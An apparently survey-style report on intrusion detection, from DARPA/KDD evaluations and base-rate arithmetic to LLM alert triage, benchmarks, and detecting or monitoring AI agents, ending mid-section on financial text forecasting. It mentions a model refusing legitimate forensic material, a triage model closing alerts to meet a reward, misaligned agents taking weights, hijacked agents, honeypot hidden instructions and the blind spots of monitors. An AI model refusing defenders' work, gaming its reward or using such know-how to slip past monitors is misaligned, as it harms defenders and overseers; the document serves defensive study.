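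People have to write every signature and choose what an anomaly detector measures. In the late 1990s, researchers increasingly hoped machine learning could do both from data. One approach was to record a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or starting another program. The detector learned which short sequences of calls occurred in normal operation and flagged runs with many unfamiliar ones. This suits programs that run with high privileges, because they have a limited job and an attacker who hijacks one usually makes it do something else.

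### The DARPA tests and the KDD Cup

In 1998, DARPA paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to run the first large common test of intrusion detectors. Real traffic would have exposed people's private messages, so the laboratory built a simulated network and generated traffic that resembled what it had observed at Air Force sites. It added more than 300 instances of 38 attacks to this traffic, ranging from attempts to overwhelm a server to exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine. The laboratory gave research groups seven weeks of labelled data for training, then tested their detectors on another two weeks.

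At ten false alarms a day, the best systems caught 63% to 93% of the attacks whose types were in the training data. They missed roughly half of the attacks of new types, including some that gave a remote attacker full control.

In 1999 the laboratory repeated the exercise with eight participating sites, Windows NT machines as well as Unix, and more than 200 instances of 58 types of attack. The data covered three weeks for training and two for testing. Most of the systems again raised fewer than ten false alarms a day, but they did poorly on new and stealthy attacks, and no system detected any instance of ten of the 58 types.

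Most researchers used the DARPA data in a form prepared for the 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition. The organisers converted the 1998 traffic into a table with one row per network connection. Each row had 41 features, such as the connection's length, the number of failed logins, and how many recent connections had gone to the same machine. The table had about 4.9 million rows for training and 311,000 for testing, and 14 types of attack appeared only in the test rows.

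The winning entry, a large collection of decision trees, correctly classified 99.5% of normal connections and 97% of denial-of-service attacks. But it correctly classified only 8% of attacks in which an outsider gains access to a machine, and 13% of those in which a user gains full control. These two kinds of attack matter most to someone worried about an AI agent breaking in. Only nine of the 24 entries did better than a simple method that gives each connection the label of the most similar one in the training data.

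About 80% of the training rows in the KDD data were attacks, because a single flood of traffic can create a huge number of connections. A program that labelled every connection an attack would have been right about 80% of the time on these rows, but wrong almost every time on a real network. Later researchers found that about 78% of the training rows were duplicates, so a method could score well by recognising the same few floods. Even so, the KDD data remained a standard test for well over a decade.

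John McHugh published a long critique of both DARPA evaluations in 2000. His main complaint was that Lincoln Laboratory had said its background traffic resembled real traffic but had not shown that it would cause false alarms at a similar rate, which the results depended on. Real networks are full of malformed packets and misconfigured machines that look suspicious but are harmless. McHugh also thought the mix of attacks had no clear relation to what a real site would face. Reporting false alarms per day was misleading too, since that number depends on how much traffic there is. Finally, the evaluations ranked systems without explaining why they missed particular attacks, though an explanation would have been more useful to the people building them.

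When the laboratory introduced new attacks, detection rates fell sharply but false alarms did not rise. Axelsson also suspects that this was because the attacks had changed between training and testing while the background traffic had not, so the detectors never encountered unfamiliar harmless activity.

In 2003, Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found direct evidence that the simulation had left traces. Every packet carries a counter that limits how many network devices can pass it on. In the 1999 data, attack packets tended to have counter values of 126 or 253, while nearly all normal packets had 127 or 254, most likely because the laboratory launched the attacks from different machines. A learning program could use this number alone to separate attacks from normal traffic, without learning anything about attacks.

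These criticisms give good reason to doubt the false alarm rates, but they matter less for the finding that detectors missed half of the new attacks. There is no reason to expect detectors to catch more of them on a network messier than the simulation.

### The base-rate problem

Axelsson asked how low a false positive rate would have to be for people to find a detector useful. His example is a small site with a few dozen computers that produce 1,000,000 audit records a day. The site has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 of the 1,000,000 records are intrusive.

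Let *I* mean that a record is intrusive and *A* that the detector raises an alert on it. The detector's precision is then P(*I*|*A*), the probability of *I* given *A*. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(*I*|*A*) = P(*I* and *A*) / P(*A*).

The numerator is the share of records that are intrusive multiplied by the share of those that the detector catches, P(*I*) × P(*A*|*I*). Alerts come from either intrusive or harmless records, so the denominator is this same product plus the corresponding one for harmless records. This gives Bayes' rule:

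P(*I*|*A*) = P(*I*) P(*A*|*I*) / [P(*I*) P(*A*|*I*) + P(not *I*) P(*A*|not *I*)].

Here P(*I*) is 20/1,000,000 = 0.00002. Suppose that the detector catches 70% of intrusive records and has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Then

P(*I*|*A*) = (0.00002 × 0.7) / (0.00002 × 0.7 + 0.99998 × 0.001) ≈ 0.014.

Only about 1.4% of alerts are correct. In whole records, the detector flags 14 of the 20 intrusive ones and about 1,000 of the 999,980 harmless ones. Lower false positive rates give much better results:

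| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 14 | 0.14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 14 | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 14 | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 14 | 93% |

Catching more intrusions improves a detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, much less than reducing false alarms does. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, even a detector that flags all 20 intrusive records would have a precision of only 2%. At 1 in 100,000, raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% raises precision only from 58% to 67%. Axelsson therefore concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms is what limits an intrusion detector.

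At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a detector that judges a million records a day one by one raises 1,000 false alarms. If it groups them into 100,000 events of ten records each, it raises 100. A security officer could perhaps look into 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson doubts that anyone would keep doing so when at most two are real. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggest that people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, although nobody had tested this for intrusion detection. Burglars have long exploited this loss of trust. They prefer to get around an alarm during working hours, when guards are used to it going off by mistake.

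The absence of an alert is also less reassuring than it appears. In Axelsson's example, a record without an alert is more than 99.99% likely to be harmless, but even without a detector, a record picked at random is 99.998% likely to be harmless.

Axelsson compared published test results with the required false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and found that the anomaly detectors' rates were at least ten times too high. The best signature detector in the DARPA tests came close to the requirement, as did a learned model of system calls. This evidence is weak because Axelsson knew of only one rigorous study of anomaly detection, and the DARPA results have the problems that McHugh described.

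The calculation is correct, but its inputs are assumptions. If intrusions were ten times as common, precision at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would be about 12% instead of 1.4%. A site can also raise precision by monitoring places where harmless activity is rare. On a honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate use, nearly every visitor is suspect, so even a crude detector will mostly be right.

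Combining evidence also helps. Suppose a site raises an alert only when two detectors agree, and each detector catches 70% of intrusive records with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. If their errors were independent, together they would catch 49% of intrusive records and wrongly flag 1 in 1,000,000 benign ones, and about 91% of their alerts would be correct. In practice, the errors are rarely independent. For example, a new backup program that copies thousands of files at night is likely to trigger both detectors.

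### Why anomaly detection did better in papers than in use

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors for networks, often with excellent results, but the systems companies used relied almost entirely on signatures. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, who had both worked on Bro, tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). In their view, the algorithms weren't bad, but intrusion detection is unusually difficult for machine learning, and researchers had underestimated how much it differed from the applications where machine learning had succeeded.

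Machine learning is generally better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than unfamiliar ones. A spam filter learns from millions of messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate. An anomaly detector usually learns only from normal traffic and has to treat everything else as a possible attack. This works only if the training data covers nearly all normal traffic, a condition Sommer and Paxson call a closed world. Real networks don't meet this condition because traffic varies enormously from hour to hour, and a new application, a popular video or a broken router can change it overnight.

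Mistakes in intrusion detection are also unusually harmful. A customer can ignore an online shop's bad book recommendation, but a false intrusion alert takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage.

Even a correct alert may be of little use. An anomaly detector might report that a machine's web traffic doesn't fit its profile, but the analyst needs to know whether this is an attack, and if so what kind. Sommer and Paxson call this the semantic gap. Language models may narrow it, since they can read the surrounding logs and propose an explanation. Part of the gap arises because policies differ between organizations. A university may allow file sharing that a bank would fire someone for, and the analyst can't tell from the traffic alone which rule applies.

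Anomaly detection works in banking, where it has advantages that network defenders lack, and this supports Sommer and Paxson's account. Card payments have a simple, uniform format, and customers report the fraudulent ones, which gives the bank a steady supply of labelled examples. The bank can also resolve many false alarms easily by texting the customer.

Sommer and Paxson wanted researchers to keep working on machine learning. They recommended choosing a narrow kind of attack, working out why the data should reveal it, and then examining the detector's mistakes in detail. They also advised testing on real traffic, with the network operators' help. SRI's Safeguard experiment had already done some of this 15 years earlier by profiling programs instead of people.

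They were not very worried about attackers who study a detector to evade it, because doing so takes effort and expertise, and most attackers in 2010 were looking for any easy victim rather than a particular one. That reasoning is weaker when the attacker is an AI agent, which can try many variations of an attack with little effort.

### The faults in published studies

Sommer and Paxson gave reasons to distrust good results, and a later study counted how often those reasons applied. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020; presented at USENIX Security in 2022) listed ten common faults and looked for them in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper and, when unsure, gave it the benefit of the doubt.

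Every paper had at least three of the faults. The most common was sampling bias, in which the data doesn't represent what the detector would encounter in use, and it was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. Data snooping, in which the model learns from information it would not have in practice, was at least partly present in 73%. This can happen when researchers mix older and newer attacks at random before dividing them into training and test data. More than half of the papers tested only in a laboratory, used unsuitable measures of performance, or failed to consider properly how an attacker might target the detector itself. The papers discussed only 22% of their faults.

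Arp and colleagues then measured the effect of such faults. They trained a detector of malicious Android apps using harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese app markets. Such a mixture can easily arise when researchers combine public data. The detector caught 96% of the malicious apps, but only 85% when the malicious apps also came from Google's store. One of its five strongest signs that an app was harmless was the web address of Google's store, so it had partly learned to tell where an app came from. Accuracy, the measure many papers put first, fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% and would have hidden most of the problem.

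In another test, the group examined a neural network for finding flaws in source code. The network relied on quirks of the data set, such as certain buffer sizes that appeared only in flawed or only in sound code. A simple linear model did better on the same data.

Only four of the 30 papers were about network intrusion, and the papers were not chosen at random, so the percentages may not hold exactly for intrusion detection. But the 49 writers of these papers who answered a survey largely agreed with the findings. All accepted that their own paper might have at least one of the faults, and 92% said laboratory-only testing was common in the field. The base-rate fallacy was one of the rarer faults, fully present in 10% of the papers, although 77% of respondents thought it was frequent in security research.

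Reviews from 2025 and 2026 still find the same faults. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) criticises data sets that model oversimplified networks and become less representative as they age, and warns that splitting data without regard to time inflates results. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) concludes that most widely used benchmarks for network detection have flaws that undermine the results and are associated with poor performance in real use. Real traffic would be better, but privacy rules make it hard to establish which parts of it were attacks, which is much the same dilemma Lincoln Laboratory faced in 1998.

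Detectors also still learn from irrelevant clues. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), on internet-connected devices such as cameras and sensors, cites experiments in which decision trees relied on port numbers and network addresses instead of the behaviour of the traffic, on data sets including KDD Cup 1999 and several newer ones. It also cites a survey of 91 studies that attributed near-perfect accuracy to unbalanced data and biased evaluation. For industrial control systems, *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026) warns that the way researchers label and divide recordings can leak information from the training data into the test. A detector may then score well for detecting an attack late, or for detecting the same one repeatedly, when the operator of a chemical plant needs one early warning.

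These works show that a near-perfect score on a public data set is still weak evidence that a detector will work. None of them repeats the count by Arp and colleagues, so they don't establish whether the faults have become less common.

Provenance-based detectors build a graph of which program started which other program, opened which file and contacted which address, then look for suspicious parts of the graph. This gives an investigator much more context than a single packet, and recent systems report almost perfect scores. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) points out that an operator can't tell from such a score how often the detector will raise an alert, how soon it will notice an attack, or whether its threshold will still be right after a longer period. Some evaluations also give a detector credit for flagging something near the attack, so the precision they report may not describe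 the alerts an analyst would receive. An earlier comparison of eight such systems by Bilot and colleagues found problems with thresholds. It also found that results varied with the model's random starting values, so a site might get a noticeably better or worse detector simply by training it again.

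## How do language models detect and investigate intrusions today?

In current systems, language models usually investigate alerts rather than raise them. Older software still scans the raw logs because it is fast and uses almost no compute per event. The model does much of a junior analyst's work. It reads the alert, looks up what else happened around the same time, and decides whether a person needs to see it.

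### One alert, from log to decision

The stages are easiest to follow in a single case, and *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) describes one in detail. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that handles an organisation's alerts. In a recorded attack scenario, a user called rebecca.blake signed in to a mail server. The server logged the sign-in and the log entry went into a SIEM, a searchable store of logs from many machines. Collecting telemetry this way gives investigators one place to look. It fails if a machine sends no logs or an intruder has switched logging off, and no later stage can make up for the missing record.

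A detector that uses little compute then compared the line with a list of rules. One rule fires on every successful login to this kind of mail server and assigns it a severity of 3 out of 15. In the researchers' sample, the rule had fired 433 times, and none of those alerts came from the attack. Rules this broad make some sense, because a later stage can discard harmless alerts but will never examine events that no rule flagged.

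The next step is sorting the alerts, which people can't keep up with. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cite a finding that security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and leave 67% of them unreviewed. A language model can connect alerts that a rule treats separately. In this case, the model found seven logins to the same account within three minutes, all from one address inside the company. Sorting doesn't always need a language model. *CORTEX* (2025) describes an earlier system, AACT, which learned which alerts to close from analysts' past actions, though such a system will also learn the analysts' mistakes.

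An agent investigates an alert by searching the security logs in the SIEM, reading the results and choosing the next search. Tsegai and colleagues' system, AIDA, divides this work among several roles. A "Strategist" gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, an "Adversary" challenges the verdict without seeing the Strategist's reasoning, and a "Judge" decides or asks for more evidence. In one case, the Strategist was 95% confident that a series of logins was an attack because they came too close together for a person to have made them. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert as a false alarm.

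Finally, a person or an automatic rule responds. If a rule had locked the account based on the Strategist's verdict, it would have shut out an employee over a harmless reconnection. Closing an alert is also a response, and it is riskier than it looks because people may never examine that alert again.

Cost and delay explain the order of the stages. AIDA took 12.7 seconds and about 11 cents per alert using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. At that rate, 4,484 alerts a day would cost about $490 and take 16 hours of processing, which a company could divide among several copies. But running AIDA on each of the million daily audit records in Axelsson's example would cost $109,000 a day. Even for alerts, *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) considers the usual delay of three to five seconds too slow for real-time work, and its design first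 routes alerts through a lightweight step.

### How well do models sort alerts?

Before building AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising a language model's work. They used 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack, and gave GPT-4.1 the same search tools each time. In the simplest approach, the model searched up to three times before answering, and it missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The other four approaches added more searches, repeated investigations or self-checks, and all did worse. One used more than six times as much text per alert and missed 70.2%.

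The main problem was that the model tended to dismiss attack alerts when its searches found nothing. With one of the approaches, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. Asking the model to check its own verdicts introduced more errors than it fixed. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and in another it corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

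AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Under its instructions, a search that finds nothing leaves the question open, and closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. The debate between models may matter less than it seems. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system while using less than a fifth of the text. It raised more false alarms, but the overall difference in quality was not statistically significant.

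A bigger problem with the result is that the task was easy. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web server errors, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample. A one-line program that escalated alerts from those two rules and closed all others would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. AIDA also missed four of the five alerts from other phases of the attack. The test is therefore better evidence that ordinary uses of a language model can fail at an easy task than that AIDA can do a hard one. A second scenario with more varied attacks is somewhat more reassuring, because AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless ones.

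The base-rate problem also affects this stage. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or about 1.2%. Because 18% of the alerts in the sample came from the attack, 95% of its escalations were correct. If only one alert in 1,000 came from an attack, about 8% of its escalations would be correct at the same error rates. An analyst would still have far fewer alerts to read, but would spend most of the day on false alarms.

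Model size was a poor guide to performance. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, did as well in AIDA as GPT-4.1. Another open-weight model with 120 billion parameters did much worse, and a third, about as small as Qwen3.5, was almost useless. An organisation that doesn't want to send its logs to an outside company may be able to run a good enough model itself if it tests several first.

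### How well do they investigate whole incidents?

Sorting an alert requires only a yes or no, but investigating an incident requires reconstructing what happened, and an early mistake can spoil every later step. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana et al., 2026) tested 11 models on 25 incidents from training sites for security analysts, with 229 questions in all. The models used the usual tools to examine network recordings, copies of computer memory, malicious files and phishing emails. A typical question was whether there was evidence of port scanning and, if so, which address it came from.

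The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered 81.7% of the questions in an average incident but got every answer right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 answered 80.7% and got every answer right in five. Most of the gap between the two measures arises because an incident had about nine questions, and a single wrong answer was enough to fail it. If each answer were independently right 81.7% of the time, all nine would be right about 16% of the time, or in four of the 25 incidents. Claude 4.5 Sonnet managed eight because its errors were concentrated in the harder incidents.

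Both models found scanning and probing easily, since these leave obvious patterns. They were weaker at identifying how the attacker first got in and what the attacker had done to hide. On the hardest memory analysis, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered a third of the questions correctly. Some weaker models gave up or repeated the same command until they ran out of turns, which an analyst can at least notice. Claude 4.5 Sonnet rarely gave up, but it gave a confident wrong answer to about 11% of the questions, and GPT-5 did so for about 15%. GPT-5 also rejected some of the material as a violation of its usage policy. The researchers had to work around these refusals, which would hinder a defender during an attack.

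*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* probably makes the job look easier than it is in one respect, because its questions specify what to investigate. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) left more of the investigation to the model in *ExCyTIn-Bench*. They simulated eight real attacks on a fictional company and stored the logs in 57 database tables. Each question starts from one alert, and the answer is a detail connected to another alert, such as the account an attacker used later. The model has to write database queries to trace the connection between the two alerts.

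A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer can earn partial credit for finding a step on the way, with 0.4 for the step just before the answer, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average at 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 at 0.582. Because the average includes partial credit, Claude Opus 4.5 got at most 61% of the answers fully correct. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 0.293, so the best score roughly doubled within a few model generations. The newest models in both tests date from late 2025, so the scores very likely understate what models can do a year later.

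There is less evidence from working security teams. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a controlled test in which analysts with AI assistance finished investigations 45–61% faster, and more accurately, than analysts without it. They also describe CyberAlly, an agent trained on two years of incident data and used alongside analysts in a simulated exercise. Average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes, and people had to review half as many alerts. The analysts first checked everything the agent produced, and let it make routine decisions only after it had proved reliable.

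Companies that sell such tools report large time savings, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that there are few independent evaluations in real operations. Analysts may also use the tools for less than the products suggest. *REFINE* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues in which analysts used language models mainly to understand alerts and rarely to decide what to do about them. *REFINE* also points out that teams keep changing their minds about which alerts deserve attention, so a system with fixed criteria gradually stops matching what its users want.

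### Why AI attackers are harder to detect

The benchmarks use attacks that people designed. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI attackers to be harder to detect, and they give three reasons.

Attacking agents can be hard to detect, partly because they can vary their behaviour. In 2025, Google documented PROMPTFLUX, a malicious program containing an instruction for Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour. A signature based on one version may not match the next. Anomaly detection also has trouble, because an attacking agent can use the same administrative tools as a company's legitimate agents. An intruding agent stands out less when the company runs many agents of its own.

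A model provider may also see only part of an attack, because attackers can use several services. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organisations by a group it considered to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had Claude Code do 80–90% of the work, so Anthropic could see much of the campaign. The people who later attacked the Mexican government used both Claude and an OpenAI model, so neither company could see the whole attack. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on private computers, no provider can see any of the activity.

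The last reason is that agents can attack hundreds of organisations at once and adapt to each. Skilled human attackers have limited time and must choose their targets, so security teams have been able to save careful investigation for a few serious cases. With agents, every victim may face an attack that deserves careful investigation, while defenders still share warnings mainly within one industry or country.

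This is partly a forecast. The security company Sophos (2026) argues that AI has changed the speed of intrusions more than their fundamentals, and that attackers who use AI still have to get in, move between machines and send data out through channels that defenders can observe. The two accounts are compatible, because an agent may leave no familiar signature and still have to take many steps, each of which gives defenders a chance to notice it.

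In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that two models could complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, although only against a small, weakly defended network. Suppose a defender has a 2% chance of noticing each step, independently of the others. The whole intrusion then goes unnoticed with probability 0.98³² ≈ 0.52. With a 5% chance per step, that probability falls to 0.95³² ≈ 0.19. Real steps are not independent, and an alarm at the last step may come too late, but the example supports the report's claim that modest improvements in detection can sharply reduce an attacker's chances.

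Mittelsteadt and colleagues call their strategy of overlapping methods "detection-in-depth". It combines automated triage, described above, with identifiers for agents, decoys and shared warnings. Triage is needed partly because the other methods will produce even more alerts. It also brings risks, such as a model closing too many alerts because it is rewarded for reducing their number.

### Identifiers for agents

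Most AI agents carry nothing that shows who runs them, so they look like any other software to the websites and databases they contact. An agent identifier is a credential that an agent presents with each request. It contains a lasting number for that agent and details such as who operates it, which model it uses and what it is allowed to do. A registry confirms that the credential is genuine and still valid.

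Mittelsteadt and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional hospital whose agent submits insurance claims. While filing a claim, the agent also requests the patient's past insurance records. The insurer's software compares the request with the agent's declared task and blocks it as out of scope. The insurer then uses the agent's identifier to trace it to the hospital, which discovers that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent.

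Identifiers help mainly with agents that have an honest operator. If a company's own agent became misaligned, it would keep presenting its credential, and the log of its actions under that credential would make the damage much easier to trace. An escaped model or a criminal's agent would have no identifier or a stolen one. A missing identifier is a reason for closer inspection only once most legitimate agents have one. Coverage has gaps even among honest operators, because an agent that works through an ordinary web browser can look just like a person and several incompatible standards are competing. Current schemes are also better at verifying who runs an agent than what the agent is doing. The report recommends starting with critical infrastructure, especially healthcare and finance, where regulators already have the power to require identifiers.

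### Honeypots for agents

Any visit to a honeypot is suspect, but it is harder to tell whether the visitor is an AI agent, because automated scanners constantly try to log in to exposed machines. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr (2024) describes building a honeypot for the AI safety organisation Palisade Research to detect such agents. It showed visitors text containing a hidden instruction, which a language model might follow but an ordinary scanner would ignore. It also measured how quickly visitors replied, because a person who followed the instruction would take longer than a model.

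In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight possible AI agents. By December 2025, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* results page listed 16.6 million attempts and 14 possible agents, three of which had passed both tests. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report more than 21 million attempts by early 2026 and still 14 possible agents, or about one per 1.5 million attempts.

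Judging by these numbers, autonomous attackers were probably rare among the programs that scan the internet for easy victims. The numbers are much weaker evidence about attacks on valuable targets, because the honeypot wasn't one. The count may also be too low, because it depends on agents obeying a hidden instruction, and developers increasingly train their models not to.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) avoids this weakness by requiring the visitor to complete tasks for a reward. In one trap, a fake server offers passwords and access keys for electrical substations. To get them, the agent has to state which model it uses, write short texts such as a record of the change it is making, and wait for slow responses. Language models differ in wording and in the details they include, so a classifier can compare the text with samples from known models. The delays and other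 small tests reveal the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands.

The method identified the right model about 90% of the time among 15 candidates, and the right harness 92% of the time among four. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the stated names no longer helped to identify the model, but the writing still did. Identifying the model could let a victim alert the company that runs it. Hugging Face, for example, could not at first tell which model had attacked it. However, the text classifier picks the closest match among its candidate models, so it would misidentify a new or privately modified model.

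Decoys can also protect real systems, if AI attackers fall for them. Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai showed 21 models lists of files, web requests and similar material, and asked which lines were worth attacking and which looked like traps. Their white paper, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), reports that the models chose to attack the bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers. When a model identified something as a trap in its reasoning, it attacked it anyway 73% of the time. The models were also better than the people at finding real weaknesses, and decoys did not distract them from those weaknesses the way they distracted people. The company concluded that decoys are good for detecting AI attackers but not for diverting them.

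The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. Marking an extra line carried no penalty, so the models had little reason to choose between the bait and the real target. In an actual attack, an attacker loses time by pursuing a decoy.

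Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes a more realistic test. The company, which sells decoys, let seven models attack a cloud computing account in 773 runs of up to two hours each. With ordinary decoys that only raise an alarm, the models reached at least one objective, such as protected data, in 70 of 71 runs. With nine additional kinds of deception, they did so in 13 of 70. Some of these wasted the attackers' time, for example by giving them encrypted files to crack. A fake security report that labelled the real targets as decoys worked especially well, reducing the runs in which four of the models reached an objective from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40.

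Tracebit has an obvious interest in this result, and other companies' networks may differ from its laboratory. Models also varied widely around the average. OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs against all the deceptions combined, though it took much longer. Tracebit says that more capable models are harder to deceive, and it expects its research to end up in their training data. Decoys therefore seem more useful for raising alarms and slowing attackers than for keeping the strongest ones out.

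### Shared warnings

An attack that is spread over many victims and services may look trivial to each of them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an international exchange that would combine reports from AI companies, cloud providers and others. For example, a cloud provider might notice an odd customer, a model provider might notice a series of odd requests, and a bank might notice an odd login. The exchange could find that all three involve the same agent. They also propose a standard format for alerts about agents, so that recipients can quickly read and act on a model provider's warning.

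Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts from the company's misuse investigations, classified the methods using a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and shared some of the results with Verizon for its annual data breach report. This helps defenders decide what to prepare for, but it can't stop an attack in progress, which would require warnings within minutes.

### How organisations watch their own agents

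An organisation can record far more about its AI agents than people could read. It can therefore use the same arrangement as for network alerts, in which a check that uses little compute examines everything and passes doubtful cases to a stronger model.

The checks that take the least compute are fixed rules, such as an alert whenever an agent opens a file outside its assigned project. Rules can also monitor decoys. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that an AI company could store files that look like model weights but have no use, and raise an alert when anyone reads or moves them. An agent that reads or moves one has exceeded its task, either because an outsider hijacked it or because it is misaligned. The next check might be a small model that scores each session for suspicion, followed by a large model that reads the suspicious sessions in full, and finally a person.

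Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 sessions a day, and 20 of them are harmful. The small model flags 95% of harmful sessions and 2% of harmless ones. The large model costs 10 cents a session. It raises an alert on 90% of the harmful sessions it reads and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Large model reads everything | Small model first, then large |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions the large model reads | 100,000 | about 2,019 |
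| Daily cost of the large model | $10,000 | about $200 |
| Harmful sessions caught | 18 | about 17 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 20 |

The company misses about one more harmful session a day this way, but it saves 98% of the cost, and its staff read 37 alerts instead of more than 1,000. The real figures would be less favourable. The harmless sessions that the small model flags are the ones that look suspicious, so the large model would probably be wrong about more than 1% of them.

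Sessions that the small model doesn't flag get no further review, so its threshold should be low enough to flag almost everything harmful, even if that causes many false alarms. The company could also send the large model a random 1% of the unflagged sessions, for about $98 a day. But if one harmful session a day gets past the small model, this sample would catch one only about every 110 days. Staged attacks would show much faster what the monitor misses.

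The company must also decide whether an agent has to wait for the monitor. If every action needs approval, the monitor can prevent harm, but a four-second check on each of 200 actions adds more than 13 minutes to a job. Having the monitor read the record afterwards doesn't delay the agent, but any harm may already have happened. A sensible compromise is to make the agent wait only before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending data outside the company.

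Chain-of-thought monitoring adds the model's written reasoning to the evidence. A second model receives the reasoning and a description of what to look for, such as a plan to get around a restriction or conceal a mistake. It returns a score, usually with an explanation, and a person reviews sessions with high scores. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents also reads the chain of thought.

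An agent's reasoning can show why it took an action when the action alone does not. If an agent deletes a log file, the record of its commands is the same whether the disk was full or the agent wanted to hide a failed test, but its reasoning may make clear which it was. This narrows the gap that Sommer and Paxson described between noticing something unusual and knowing what it means. The reasoning may also reveal the plan before the agent acts, which gives the monitor time to stop it.

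The method depends on the model writing reasoning that people can read and that reflects what the model is really doing. Even honest reasoning may predict the model's next action poorly. In Horizon3.ai's test, models that had just described something as a trap usually attacked it anyway. A monitor given only the reasoning might have predicted that they would leave it alone, so it needs to check the actions as well.

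## How well can machine learning forecast financial risk from text?

Machine learning can forecast some financial risks from text, but text usually adds only a little to a good forecast based on numbers. Finance is an unusually good field for measuring this because thousands of companies have to describe their troubles publicly every year, and share prices and court records later show which ones got into difficulty.

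### From words to a forecast

The text may be a company's annual report, a stream of news, or the transcript of an earnings call, in which executives present the latest results and answer analysts' questions. A program turns the text into numbers, such as how often each word occurs, and a statistical model combines them into a forecast. The model may predict bankruptcy, loan default, or volatility, which is how much a share's returns vary.

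If a share closes at price *Pₜ* on day *t*, its return that day is *rₜ* = *Pₜ*/*Pₜ₋₁* − 1. Its volatility over *n* days is the standard deviation of the returns,

*v* = √[Σ (*rₜ* − *r̄*)² / (*n* − 1)],

where *r̄* is their average. Suppose a share gains 1%, loses 1%, gains 2%, loses 2% and then ends a day unchanged. The average return is zero and the squares add up to 10, so the volatility is √(10/4) ≈ 1.6% a day. A share that lost exactly 1% every day would have a volatility of zero, because volatility measures instability rather than loss.

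*Predicting Risk from Financial Reports with Regression* (Kogan, Levin and colleagues, 2009) used annual reports to forecast stock volatility over the following year. It forecast volatility instead of returns because returns are much harder to predict. If public reports revealed which shares would rise, investors would buy them at once and the opportunity to profit would disappear. Trading on a volatility forecast is more expensive, so volatility can stay predictable.

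One version of their model counts single words and two-word phrases. If *cⱼ* is the number of times term *j* occurs, the forecast *v̂* is given by

log *v̂* = *b* + Σ *wⱼ* log(1 + *cⱼ*).

The program learns the constant *b* and the weights *wⱼ* from past reports. Because of the logarithm, the twentieth mention of a word matters much less than the first. The table scores two invented companies using four of the weights that Kogan and colleagues' program learned from reports of 2001–2005.

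| Term | Weight | Count, company A | Contribution | Count, company B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| loss | 0.026 | 40 | +0.097 | 5 | +0.047 |
| net loss | 0.018 | 20 | +0.055 | 0 | 0 |
| going concern | 0.014 | 5 | +0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| net income | −0.018 | 2 | −0.020 | 30 | −0.062 |
| Total | | | +0.157 | | −0.015 |

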